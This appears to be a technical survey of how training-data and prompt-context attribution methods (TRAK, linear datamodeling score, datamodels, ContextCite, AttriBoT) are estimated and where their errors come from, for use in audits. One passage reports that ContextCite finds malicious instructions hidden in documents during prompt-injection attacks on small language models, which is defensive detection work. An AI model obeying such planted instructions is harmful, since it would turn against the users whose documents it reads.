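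Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, make variants of each trained model in two other ways. Dropout switches off random units in the network and needs no further training. LoRA trains a small add-on to the model while leaving the original weights unchanged, which takes a little more training but makes the scores faster to compute. For TRAK, they got similar results when they applied dropout only to compute the weight $q$ and took the kernel term from the original models. This saves time because $q$ needs no gradients. They report savings of up to 80% in training time, 60% in the time to compute scores and 80% in storage, at similar attribution quality. The tests used small image classifiers and a music generator, each with 5,000 training examples, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

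These variants are not independent, which matters more for the standard error than for the ranking. Suppose scores have a variance of 0.01 between training runs and a further 0.04 between variants of the same run (both invented). For a simple average over five runs with 20 variants each, the variance is

$$\frac{0.01}{5} + \frac{0.04}{100} = 0.0024$$

which gives a standard error of 0.049. Treating the hundred members as independent gives $\sqrt{0.05/100} = 0.022$, less than half as much. More variants barely help, since the first term depends only on the number of runs. When using a jackknife, the auditor should therefore leave out a whole run with all its variants, which means that an ensemble built from one base model has no usable standard error at all.

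### From examples to sources

For a source with many examples, the natural estimate of reliance is the sum of their scores. This sum can be much steadier than its parts. If $n$ scores each have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{SD}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\tau_i\Big) = \sigma\sqrt{n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

Suppose 400 examples each have a true score of 0.005 and a noise standard deviation of 0.02. A single score is useless because the noise is four times the signal. If the errors are independent, the sum is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the signal is five times the noise. A correlation of only 0.05 between the errors raises the standard deviation to 1.83, which makes the sum little better than a coin toss for judging whether reliance exceeds a limit of 2.

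Some correlation is likely, since all the scores come from the same models and contain the same gradient $\phi(z)$. Examples from one source may also resemble each other, which makes their errors move together. But redundancy can also make errors negatively correlated. If two documents state the same fact, one training run may depend more on the first and another run more on the second, so each score varies a lot while their sum stays nearly constant. Because correlation can raise or lower the variance of the sum, an auditor should not add up the variances of the separate scores. The safe method is to sum the scores and then apply the jackknife to the total.

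In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured whether grouping improves stability. They trained a small tabular foundation model on 5,000 artificial tasks. Such a model predicts missing labels in a table from the labelled rows it receives as input. Each task had a record of how a generator had made it, such as whether some values were missing or whether the data contained a misleading shortcut. These recorded mechanisms serve as sources, although one task can have several, unlike a document with a single publisher.

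They define stability as the average rank correlation between the scores from different seeds or checkpoints, taken over all pairs. For TRAK, it was 0.78 when they ranked tasks and 0.84 when they ranked mechanisms. The three other methods they tested also became more stable with grouping, by 0.02 to 0.06. (The introduction gives overall figures of 0.82 and 0.86, which match none of the methods in the results.)

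This is modest support for grouping. The two figures are hard to compare because one comes from ranking thousands of tasks and the other from ranking a much shorter list of mechanisms. Bouadi and colleagues also rescale the scores and average them over the tasks with each mechanism before ranking the mechanisms, so the 0.84 describes the order of averages, not the size of a source's total. Two runs could rank the mechanisms in the same order and still disagree about whether any of them exceeds a limit.

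The same study tested whether the scores identify tasks that matter by removing the 10% of tasks with the highest TRAK scores and retraining. ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, fell by 0.004 on real data sets, only 0.001 more than after removing random tasks. That difference is too small to mean much, because removing different random sets of 5% of the tasks gave results with a standard deviation of 0.004. TRAK's rankings were fairly repeatable in this experiment, but there was little evidence that they identified the tasks that matter.

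### Errors that stay in the average

Tong and colleagues analyse the errors in TRAK's approximations. They compare two extreme cases: a training example's influence on the model's output for that same example, which should be large, and its influence on the output for an unrelated example, which should be small. In their theory, treating the network as linear can cause an error as large as the influence itself in both cases. The formula for leaving out one example adds very little error. The random projection shrinks the scores, reducing large influences more than small ones.

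Their simulation of a classifier with three labels and 200 parameters shows the consequences. The table gives the 5th percentile of the large influences and the 95th percentile of the small ones. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, the two groups are mostly separate.

| Score | Low end, same example | High end, unrelated example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
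| After treating the model as linear | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, $k$ = 50% of parameters | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, $k$ = 25% of parameters | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, $k$ = 10% of parameters | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

The theory supports using TRAK to find the most influential examples, provided that the projection isn't too short, and it explains part of the benefit of ensembles. For a model with $d$ parameters, a projection of length $k$ multiplies large influences by about $k/d$ and small ones by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. A simple average over $M$ models, each with a new projection, divides the small ones by a further $\sqrt{M}$, because they are mostly noise that cancels, but leaves the large ones at their reduced size. More models can therefore make up for a short projection when the aim is to tell strong influences from weak ones.

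The main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples and a well-behaved loss, which rules out most large neural networks. Tong and colleagues only sketch the case with more parameters than examples, though they report a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. If the same scaling held for the 300-million-parameter language model in the TRAK paper, which used $k = 4{,}000$, strong influences would come out about 75,000 times too small. That figure is too speculative to take literally, but it gives reason to doubt that the scores are in real log-odds units.

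Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude, and part of the reason may be that TRAK omits a term from the regression formula. The formula has $(\Phi^\top R\, \Phi)^{-1}$, where $R$ contains the value $p_i(1-p_i)$ for each training example, while TRAK has $(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}$. Park and colleagues dropped $R$ because the LDS on CIFAR-2 was 0.499 without it and 0.403 with it. If the model gives every training example a probability of 0.9, each of these values is 0.09, and dropping $R$ makes every score about eleven times too small but leaves the ranking unchanged.

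This kind of bias makes a larger ensemble more dangerous for an audit. Suppose the true reliance on a withdrawn data set is 1.2, the limit is 1.0, and TRAK's average settles at 0.4. With four models and a standard error of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about $-0.55$ to 1.35, so the auditor can't rule out a breach. With a hundred models, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the interval narrows to roughly 0.28 to 0.52, so the auditor would confidently clear a developer who had breached the limit.

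Retraining a few models without a known source and comparing the real change with TRAK's total gives an idea of the bias. The known source has to resemble the source under audit if the comparison is used as a conversion factor, because the bias can depend on the strength of the influence. If strong influences shrink by $k/d$ and weak ones by $\sqrt{k/d}$, then at $k/d = 0.01$ strong influences need multiplying by 100 and weak ones by 10. Applying the factor from a strong source to a weak one would overstate the reliance on the weak source tenfold.

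## How error enters the retraining test of attribution methods

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the standard test of an attribution method, compares the method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models. Those outputs vary with the random seed, so the LDS is also an estimate, and it is usually too low.

### From retrained models to one score

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS together with TRAK. They compute it in four steps:

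1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each half the size of the full set, and train five models on each subset.
2. Pick one test example, known as a query, and average the outputs of the five models for each subset.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averages. Repeat this for 2,000 queries and take the mean.

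A Spearman correlation is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between ranks. Suppose the predictions for four subsets are 1.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and the models' average outputs are 2.0, 1.5, 2.3 and 0.8. The two orders agree except that the top two subsets are swapped, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8.

Vary and colleagues separate three sources of error in this result: the random seeds of the retrained models, noise in the attribution scores, and the limited number of subsets. All three tend to pull the LDS towards zero. To measure them, they trained 28,000 models on random halves of three data sets:

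- 12,000 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each)
- 8,000 copies of the language model BERT on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question (400 subsets with 20 seeds each)
- 8,000 copies of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text (400 subsets with 20 seeds each)

### Noise in the retrained models

The output of a model retrained on a subset of the training data is the average output for that subset over all possible seeds, plus a deviation due to the seed used. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the average output across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of this deviation. The noise-to-signal ratio is $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / \sigma_F^2$.

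The seed's deviation has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. It does increase the variance of the outputs, which appears in the denominator of a correlation. With $R$ seeds per subset, the expected Pearson correlation is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. The table applies the formula to a method with a true correlation of 0.50, using Vary and colleagues' estimates of the median ratios across queries.

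| Data set | Noise-to-signal ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.385 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, a new seed typically changes the output more than a new random half of the data does. Even a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. More subsets would narrow the bootstrap intervals that Park and colleagues report, but the intervals would still center on the attenuated value of 0.385 rather than on 0.50.

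For any one query, attenuation shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so methods tested on the same retrained models should mostly keep their order. Comparing scores from tests with different numbers of seeds is riskier, because an unchanged method could score 0.24 in one paper and 0.385 in another.

The ratio also depends on how much data the test removes. If the effects of removing examples are additive and the seed variance stays the same, removing a random 1% of the data instead of half makes the variance across subsets about 25 times smaller. The CIFAR-10 ratio would rise to about 87, and a perfect method would score about 0.11 with one seed. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this problem in their 1% tests of MAGIC by fixing the seed.

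The ratios for QNLI and WikiText-2 may be low partly because those models started from pretrained weights, while the CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained from scratch. The three data sets also differ in task and model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining. GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, and the experiments do not include a language model trained from scratch, so the ratio for pretraining a large language model could be quite different.

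### Subtracting the noise

Averaging over more seeds reduces attenuation slowly. At the CIFAR-10 ratio, raising the observed value from 0.385 to 0.49 would take about 84 seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the seed variance and subtract it, which takes as few as two seeds per subset.

Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 0.2715 across subsets, and models trained on the same subset with different seeds have a variance of 0.343 (both invented to match the CIFAR-10 ratio). Averaging two seeds halves the noise to 0.1715, so the variance due to the data is $0.2715 - 0.1715 = 0.10$. If the observed correlation is 0.303, the corrected value is

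$$0.303 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2715}{0.10}} \approx 0.50$$

Under the error bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, halving the error takes about four times as many retrainings with the correction, compared with about eight times as many with plain averaging, because averaging needs more seeds as well as more subsets. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over twenty seeds.

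The correction works better for an average over many queries than for a single one. With 100 subsets and roughly normal outputs, the estimate of 0.10 in the example would have a standard error of almost 0.05, because it is a small difference between two larger noisy numbers. For some queries the difference can be negative, and the basic algorithm then returns a correlation of zero. Vary and colleagues therefore kept the corrected variance in their experiments at or above a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this floor leaves some attenuation in any query whose ratio is above 6. CIFAR-10 probably has some of those, since 3.43 is only the median ratio.

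The main reported reduction in retraining applies to a more modest goal, which is to reproduce the usual five-seed LDS, attenuation included, from two seeds per subset. This took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy. If the reduction carried over to the standard protocol of Park and colleagues, 100 to 240 models would be enough instead of 500.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the seeds are independent of each other and of the attribution method's own randomness, which a tester can usually arrange. The WikiText-2 experiment instead uses the same seeds for every subset. Vary and colleagues subtract each seed's average effect, but acknowledge that some dependence between subsets can remain.

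The other assumption is that predictions and average outputs are jointly normal. The attenuation formula doesn't need this, but converting a Pearson correlation into the Spearman correlation of the LDS does:

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

A Pearson correlation of 0.50 converts to a Spearman correlation of 0.48, so the conversion matters little here. Across 220 combinations of data set, method, ensemble size and number of seeds, the departure from what normality implies averaged less than 0.006. But WikiText-2 outputs looked less normal as more seeds went into the average, which suggests that the average outputs aren't normal. The conversion is a good approximation in these experiments, but a tester with other data should check it again.

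### Noise in the scores and the number of subsets

Noise in the attribution scores attenuates the LDS in the same way. Let $c$ be the variance of this noise across subsets, divided by the variance of the noise-free predictions. A tester who has measured the correlation for an average of $K$ attribution runs can forecast it for $E$ runs:

$$\rho_E = \rho_K \sqrt{\frac{1 + c/K}{1 + c/E}}$$

Two runs are enough to estimate $c$, because subtracting one run's predictions from the other's cancels the signal and leaves only noise. If the correlation is 0.30 with two runs and $c$ is 4, we would expect a correlation of 0.47 with twenty runs.

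With two runs, Vary and colleagues' forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. Single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 was noisier and needed five runs. The forecasts are for a typical ensemble of a given size, so a particular ensemble may do somewhat better or worse.

The formula also roughly fits Park and colleagues' figures for TRAK on CIFAR-2. The rise from 0.096 with one model to 0.203 with five implies that $c$ is about 33, which predicts 0.48 for a hundred models. The measured value was 0.516. An exact match would be surprising, since TRAK multiplies two separate averages and the formula assumes a simple one. By this calculation, even an infinitely large ensemble would reach only about 0.56, partly because the five-seed outputs are noisy and partly because TRAK's approximations have errors that ensembles do not remove.

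The number of subsets causes a bias that is specific to rank correlations. With $M$ subsets, the expected sample value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \rho + \frac{3(\tau - \rho)}{M + 1}$$

Here $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions order correctly minus the share they order incorrectly. It is usually closer to zero than Spearman's. For normal data with a true Spearman correlation of 0.50, $\tau$ is about 0.35, so the expected LDS is 0.46 with ten subsets and 0.495 with a hundred.

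For a single query with 100 subsets, this bias of 0.005 hardly matters next to a standard error of about 0.08. But averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the random error and leaves the bias as it was. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the bias became the larger part of the error. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M - 2}$$

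With the correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it, and only four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% of the LDS. The four-subset result still required 160 retrained models, 40 for each subset, and attribution scores from 100 TRAK models. It is also for the average over 2,000 queries. For a single query, four subsets can be ordered in only 24 ways, which is far too few to judge a method.

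### A steady LDS with unsteady scores

In *dattri*, an open-source library for comparing attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much the LDS changes across repeats of the test. In one experiment, they attributed five models trained with different seeds and tested all five on the same subsets. In the other, they kept the attributed model's seed fixed and drew five new sets of subsets. They ran both experiments on a small network trained on MNIST and a larger one trained on CIFAR-2. The error bars were small except for methods whose LDS was close to zero.

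Those error bars show the standard error of a mean of five, so the standard deviation of a single LDS would be about 2.2 times as large. Deng and colleagues trained one model per subset, which lowers the score by a similar amount in every repetition, so the bars don't show this attenuation. Their benchmark also reports each method's best result from a search over settings, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

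The LDS can be this steady even when the individual attribution scores are not. Suppose a method scores 5,000 training examples, and the independent noise in those scores has four times the variance of the true values. Two runs of the method will then give scores with a correlation of only $1/(1+4) = 0.20$. Many examples that look important in the first run will look unimportant in the second.

A prediction for a random half of the data is the sum of 2,500 of these scores, and across subsets the sums have the same ratio of noise to signal as the scores. With noise-free outputs and many subsets, the correlation is therefore about $1/\sqrt{1+4} = 0.45$ in each run. It changes by only about 0.01 between runs because the amount of noise stays about the same, even though the noise itself differs. Averaging over 500 queries reduces this variation further.

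The average over queries can also hide large differences between them. A mean LDS of 0.40 could come from a correlation of 0.40 for every query, or from 0.80 for half of them and zero for the rest, in which case the audited answer may belong to either half.

### The size of one source's effect

The LDS tests predictions for random halves of the data, in which no source is completely missing. If a source has 400 examples in a large training set, about 95% of these halves contain between 180 and 220 of them. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a method can predict the effect of removing all 400.

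*Concept-TRAK* (2025) makes a similar objection for image generators. When many training images share an attribute, plenty of them remain after half the data has gone, and the effect of removals can rise sharply once enough of the images are missing. (It describes the standard test as removing the most influential half. The random halves of the original protocol would leave even more of these images in place.)

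*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* shows that predicting performance well on other subsets of the training data does not guarantee predicting it well when a whole source is removed. The researchers trained small transformers on combinations of 24 groups of data, where several groups taught the same arithmetic relation. They then fitted various models to predict a transformer's performance from the groups in its training data, and tested these models on new combinations and on the removal of every group that taught one relation.

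| Fitted model | Error on new combinations (relative) | Error on removing all sources of a relation (log-probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Sparse cubic polynomial | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Tensor train, the best on both tests | 0.071 | 1.395 |

The cubic model's error was less than half the linear model's on new combinations but more than twice as large on removal. Even the best model was typically off by 1.4, a factor of four in probability, which is too much for an audit with a limit of one log-odds unit. The task was built to have strong interactions between groups, so ordinary data may be easier.

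A low LDS does not prove that scores are wrong, either, because the error can come from adding them up to make a prediction. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives another example, in which a model succeeds only if its data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, a fair division of the credit gives each group a score of 1/4, so adding the scores predicts 1/2 for every pair of groups. Four of the six pairs succeed and two fail, but the LDS over these pairs is undefined because the predictions are all equal.

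An attribution method can rank the effects of removing groups of examples well but misjudge their size, even when the groups are coherent. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five data sets. For each data set, they measured the effect of removing each of 1,700 groups, which ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They made many of the groups coherent by choosing examples with shared features or similar gradients. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the errors were often large, and influence functions mostly underestimated the effects.

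Influence functions underestimate the effect of removing a group of training data largely because they use the curvature of the loss on the full data, while the real effect depends mostly on the curvature that remains after the removal. If the group supplies 80% of the curvature in some direction, the weights move about five times as far in that direction as predicted. A source that is almost the only one on its subject is likely to supply such a large share. If the audit sets a ceiling on reliance, the error favours the developer because the predicted reliance is too low. Koh and colleagues also construct cases where the prediction isn't an underestimate, so an auditor can't treat it as a guaranteed lower bound.

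Removing one known source gives a rough idea of a method's bias, but an audit needs a calibration check on many sources, in the same units as the limit. Koh and colleagues plot predicted against actual effects for their groups, with a line of slope 1 marking exact predictions. An auditor could do the same with, for example, 20 known sources similar to the audited one in size and overlap with other data. Some should have effects near the limit and some almost none.

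Suppose the auditor trains five models without each of the 20 sources and 20 models on the full data, for 120 runs in total. These use about half as much compute as the 500 half-size runs of the standard LDS. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.6 between seeds, each measured effect has a standard error of 0.3. Part of this error comes from the full-data models, which all 20 effects share, so it shifts every effect by the same amount.

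The auditor then fits a straight line that predicts the actual effects from the attribution totals. A slope of 3 would mean that the totals are about a third of the right size, which the LDS cannot show. If the variance around the line is 0.25, seed noise in the five models without each source accounts for $0.36/5 = 0.072$ of it. The remaining 0.178, a standard deviation of 0.42, is the method's own error from source to source. If the line has a slope of 3 and passes through zero, an attribution total of 0.4 for the audited source becomes a reliance of 1.2. The typical error of at least 0.42 makes this estimate too imprecise to show a breach of a limit of 1.0.

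Noise in the attribution totals flattens the fitted line. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the noise-free totals, a true slope of 1 becomes 0.8. The flatter slope is still the right one for converting a new total, provided that the auditor computed the new total with the same method and ensemble size as the totals used to fit the line.

Pretraining a large language model 120 times is infeasible. The auditor could calibrate on a smaller model, or only on sources used in fine-tuning, but would then have to assume that the slope carries over to the model under audit.

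## How ablation surrogates are fitted and where they fit badly

Retraining a model 120 times takes a lot of compute, but testing a passage in a prompt takes only one more run of the same model. An auditor can therefore run the model with many different combinations of passages deleted, fit a surrogate to the results, and use its weights as provenance scores. If the surrogate fits badly, the scores are wrong, and running more ablations corrects only some of the errors.

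### One recipe for training data and prompts

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted surrogates to the effects of removing training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted their recipe to prompts in ContextCite. It has four steps:

1. Draw random masks. A mask has one entry per source, which is 1 if the source stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Produce the output under each mask. For training data, this means training a new model on the examples that stay. For a prompt, it means deleting the other passages and running the same model again.
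3. Record how strongly the model still favours the original answer, usually in log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from the masks, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The weight of a source is its score.

The usual method for step 4 is LASSO regression, which chooses the intercept $b$ and the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

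$n$ is the number of masks, $d$ is the number of sources, $y_j$ is the output under mask $j$, and $v_{ji}$ is mask $j$'s entry for source $i$. The first term measures the squared error of the fit, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the sources often outnumber the masks. With 98 sentences and 32 masks, infinitely many sets of weights fit the results perfectly, and the penalty favours those with few non-zero weights. This works well if only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the required number of ablations grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number of sources. The requirement therefore roughly doubles if the answer depends on twice as many sentences, but rises only slightly if the prompt is twice as long.

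Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They recorded each classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, which equals the log-odds when there are only two labels. They used the same classifiers for every test image but fitted a separate surrogate, with 50,000 weights, for each image. At 17 seconds per classifier, training would take about a week on eight GPUs.

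The surrogates predicted results for new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. Some of that correlation comes from the intercepts, because the figure pools many images and some are easier than others, but Ilyas and colleagues also show a strong linear relation within single images. When they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. This result is better evidence for an audit than the test on random halves.

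### ContextCite in 2024

ContextCite keeps each sentence of the prompt with probability one half and always sets $\alpha$ to 0.01. With 32 ablations, attributing a response takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, and the same runs can be reused for every statement in the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering benchmarks and one news summarization benchmark. The average prompt length ranged from 32 to 166 sentences across the benchmarks. They measured performance with the LDS, using passages in place of training examples, and with the top-$k$ drop, which is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences are deleted. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and deleting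 one sentence at a time. Using 256 ablations could improve it further, and it also did better than the alternatives in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

The LDS was lower when the sources were single words than when they were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on more sources when the sources are words, or that words may depend more strongly on each other. More ablations would help with the first problem but not the second.

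ContextCite is also good at finding malicious instructions hidden in a document. The planted text got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85% in two sets of about 20 attacks each. However, this task only requires the right source to rank first.

The size of a score is hard to interpret for long answers. In one published example, a sentence from a news article has a weight of 34.3 for one sentence of the summary, so it multiplies the odds of that exact wording by about 800 trillion. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes in each add up to a huge change in log-odds. A threshold of one log-odds unit may be sensible for a yes-or-no answer, but almost any relevant passage would exceed it for a full sentence. An audit standard should therefore require either a short answer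 or a log-probability divided by the number of tokens.

### Four parts of the fit error

| Part of the error | Do more ablations reduce it? | What else reduces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few ablations | Yes | Dividing the prompt into fewer, larger sources |
| Shrinkage from the penalty | Only if $\alpha$ falls too | Refitting without the penalty on fresh masks |
| Interactions between sources | No | Interaction terms or direct deletion |
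| Sampling noise in regenerated answers | Yes | Scoring the original answer instead |

With too few ablations, the surrogate fits coincidences in the masks as if they were effects. If a harmless sentence happens to appear in most of the runs where the answer is likely, it may get a positive weight. These errors don't show up in the runs used for fitting. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, surrogates fitted to 300,000 models without the penalty predicted results for new subsets worse than surrogates fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

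The penalty introduces an error of its own because it pulls every weight towards zero. If the masks keep each source with probability one half and there are many of them, the LASSO weight is approximately

$$w_i^{\text{LASSO}} = \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\max(|w_i| - 4\alpha,\ 0)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight without a penalty. The factor of 4 arises because a mask entry that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each weight loses 0.04 and any weight smaller than that becomes zero. (Rescaling the masks or the outputs before fitting changes the amount.)

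Reducing a source's weight by 0.04 hardly matters if the source is strong, but it can hide a document whose effect is spread over many sentences. If a document has 60 sentences with a weight of 0.03 each, its total reliance is 1.8, but the surrogate gives every sentence a weight of zero. If the auditor treats the whole document as one source, the surrogate gives it a weight of 1.76. The surrogate should therefore be fitted with the sources named in the audit standard.

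More ablations don't remove this shrinkage if $\alpha$ stays fixed. Ilyas and colleagues instead choose the penalty for each test image by checking predictions on a separate set of models, which usually weakens the penalty as the data grow. An auditor can also use the LASSO only to select sources, then estimate their weights without a penalty. This second fit needs fresh masks, because a source that looked strong by chance under the first masks would look strong again if the auditor reused them.

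Ablating parts of a prompt adds sampling noise only if the auditor regenerates the answer under each mask. ContextCite calculates the probability of the original answer, which is the same every time for a given mask, apart from rounding. But some commercial models do not provide token probabilities, and an auditor may want to count a reworded answer as the same answer. In both cases the auditor has to generate several answers under each mask and count how many match the original.

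If the true probability of a match under some mask is 0.9 and the auditor generates 20 answers, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of roughly 0.75. There is also a 12% chance that all 20 match, which makes the estimate infinite. Logistic regression avoids infinite values by fitting the individual matches and failures. For a fixed number of runs, one answer under each of many masks gives steadier weights than many answers under a few masks, though a few repeats are useful for measuring the noise. In datamodels, the noise comes from training randomness, since every mask requires a new model with its own seed.

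### Two passages with the same fact

Interactions between sources are the hardest problem to fix, because a linear surrogate assumes that each source has the same effect whatever other sources are present. Deletion can create interactions even between passages about different things. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a prompt has a sentence about John, then one about Charlie, then one that begins with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

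Redundancy shows the problem most clearly. Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, and the model gives the answer with probability 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. (The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the example uses probabilities.) Fitting a linear model without a penalty to all four masks gives

$$g = 0.25 + 0.5\,v_A + 0.5\,v_B$$

| Passages present | Actual output | Prediction |
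|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Each prediction is off by 0.25. The squared errors sum to 0.25, and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean sum to 0.75, so $R^2$, the share of variance the surrogate explains, is $1 - 0.25/0.75 = 0.67$.

The surrogate predicts a drop of 0.5 from deleting A, but the actual drop is zero because B remains. If the limit for A were 0.3, an auditor relying on the surrogate would report a breach even though deleting A alone changes nothing. Deleting both passages causes a drop of 1, which the sum of the weights predicts correctly.

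Running more ablations makes the surrogate's weights more precise but does not correct its misfit. If random masks cover A and B along with other passages in a longer prompt, and only A and B affect the output, the standard error of each weight is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ ablations. This is 0.09 with 32 ablations and 0.03 with 256. The estimates settle at 0.5, but the prediction for deleting A remains wrong by 0.5. An interval around a surrogate weight shows how much the weight would vary with new masks and does not include this error.

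The sum of the weights is correct here only because there are two copies. With $k$ copies, a passage makes a difference only when all the other copies are absent, so its weight is $0.5^{k-1}$.

| Copies | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Actual cost of deleting all | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.16 |

With five copies, the surrogate misses more than two-thirds of the reliance. This could easily happen in an audit of a fact that appears throughout a long patient record.

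The weights also can't be used to distinguish substitutes from passages that the model needs together. Suppose the answer requires both A and B, so the output is 1 only when both are present, and deleting either one now lowers it to 0. The linear fit again gives each passage a weight of 0.5 with an $R^2$ of 0.67, and only the intercept changes, to $-0.25$.

The weight of 0.5 measures what *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* calls the average marginal effect, which is the expected change from adding an item to a random subset of the others. Passage A adds 1 when B is absent and nothing when B is present, so the average is 0.5 if the masks keep each passage half the time. If they kept each passage 90% of the time, B would be absent 10% of the time and the weight would be 0.1. Deleting A from the full prompt gives an effect of zero because B is still present.

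These are three different estimands, so the audit specification has to state the keep rate whenever it defines reliance by a surrogate weight. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at keep rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the training data and found that each rate was better for predicting some kinds of removal and worse for others.

### Later methods and what they save

Most work since ContextCite has tried to reduce the number or cost of model runs, which does little about interactions.

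*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returns to deleting one source at a time. It doesn't fit a surrogate to random masks, so its scores aren't affected by shrinkage or by coincidences in the masks. It reuses stored calculations for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the work. It also deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most, and it can use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Its main accuracy test, however, checks only whether it finds the sources with unusually large effects.

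Deleting one source at a time gives redundant passages A and B a score of zero each. The paragraph shortcut makes the result harder to predict. If A and B are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph has no effect, and AttriBoT may discard both before scoring their sentences. If it keeps A's paragraph for some other reason and discards B's, A becomes the only copy left and gets the full score of 1. Liu and colleagues assume that the effects of the sentences in a paragraph add up to the effect of the paragraph. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several documents, the correlation between the two was 0.97. That supports the shortcut for typical questions, but individual prompts may still be exceptions.

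In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) score new answers without running new ablations. They use ablations on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each attention head, the part of a language model that determines how strongly it draws on each earlier token. They then calculate scores for a new answer from its attention weights alone. These scores were about as good as scores from many ablations, but an auditor who uses this method has no ablations of the audited answer to check the fit against.

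Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose the masks adaptively. Their algorithm maintains a probability distribution over the weights of a linear surrogate. In each round it draws one set of weights, keeps the passages whose weights are positive, scores the original answer, and updates the distribution. More of its runs therefore include passages that seem useful.

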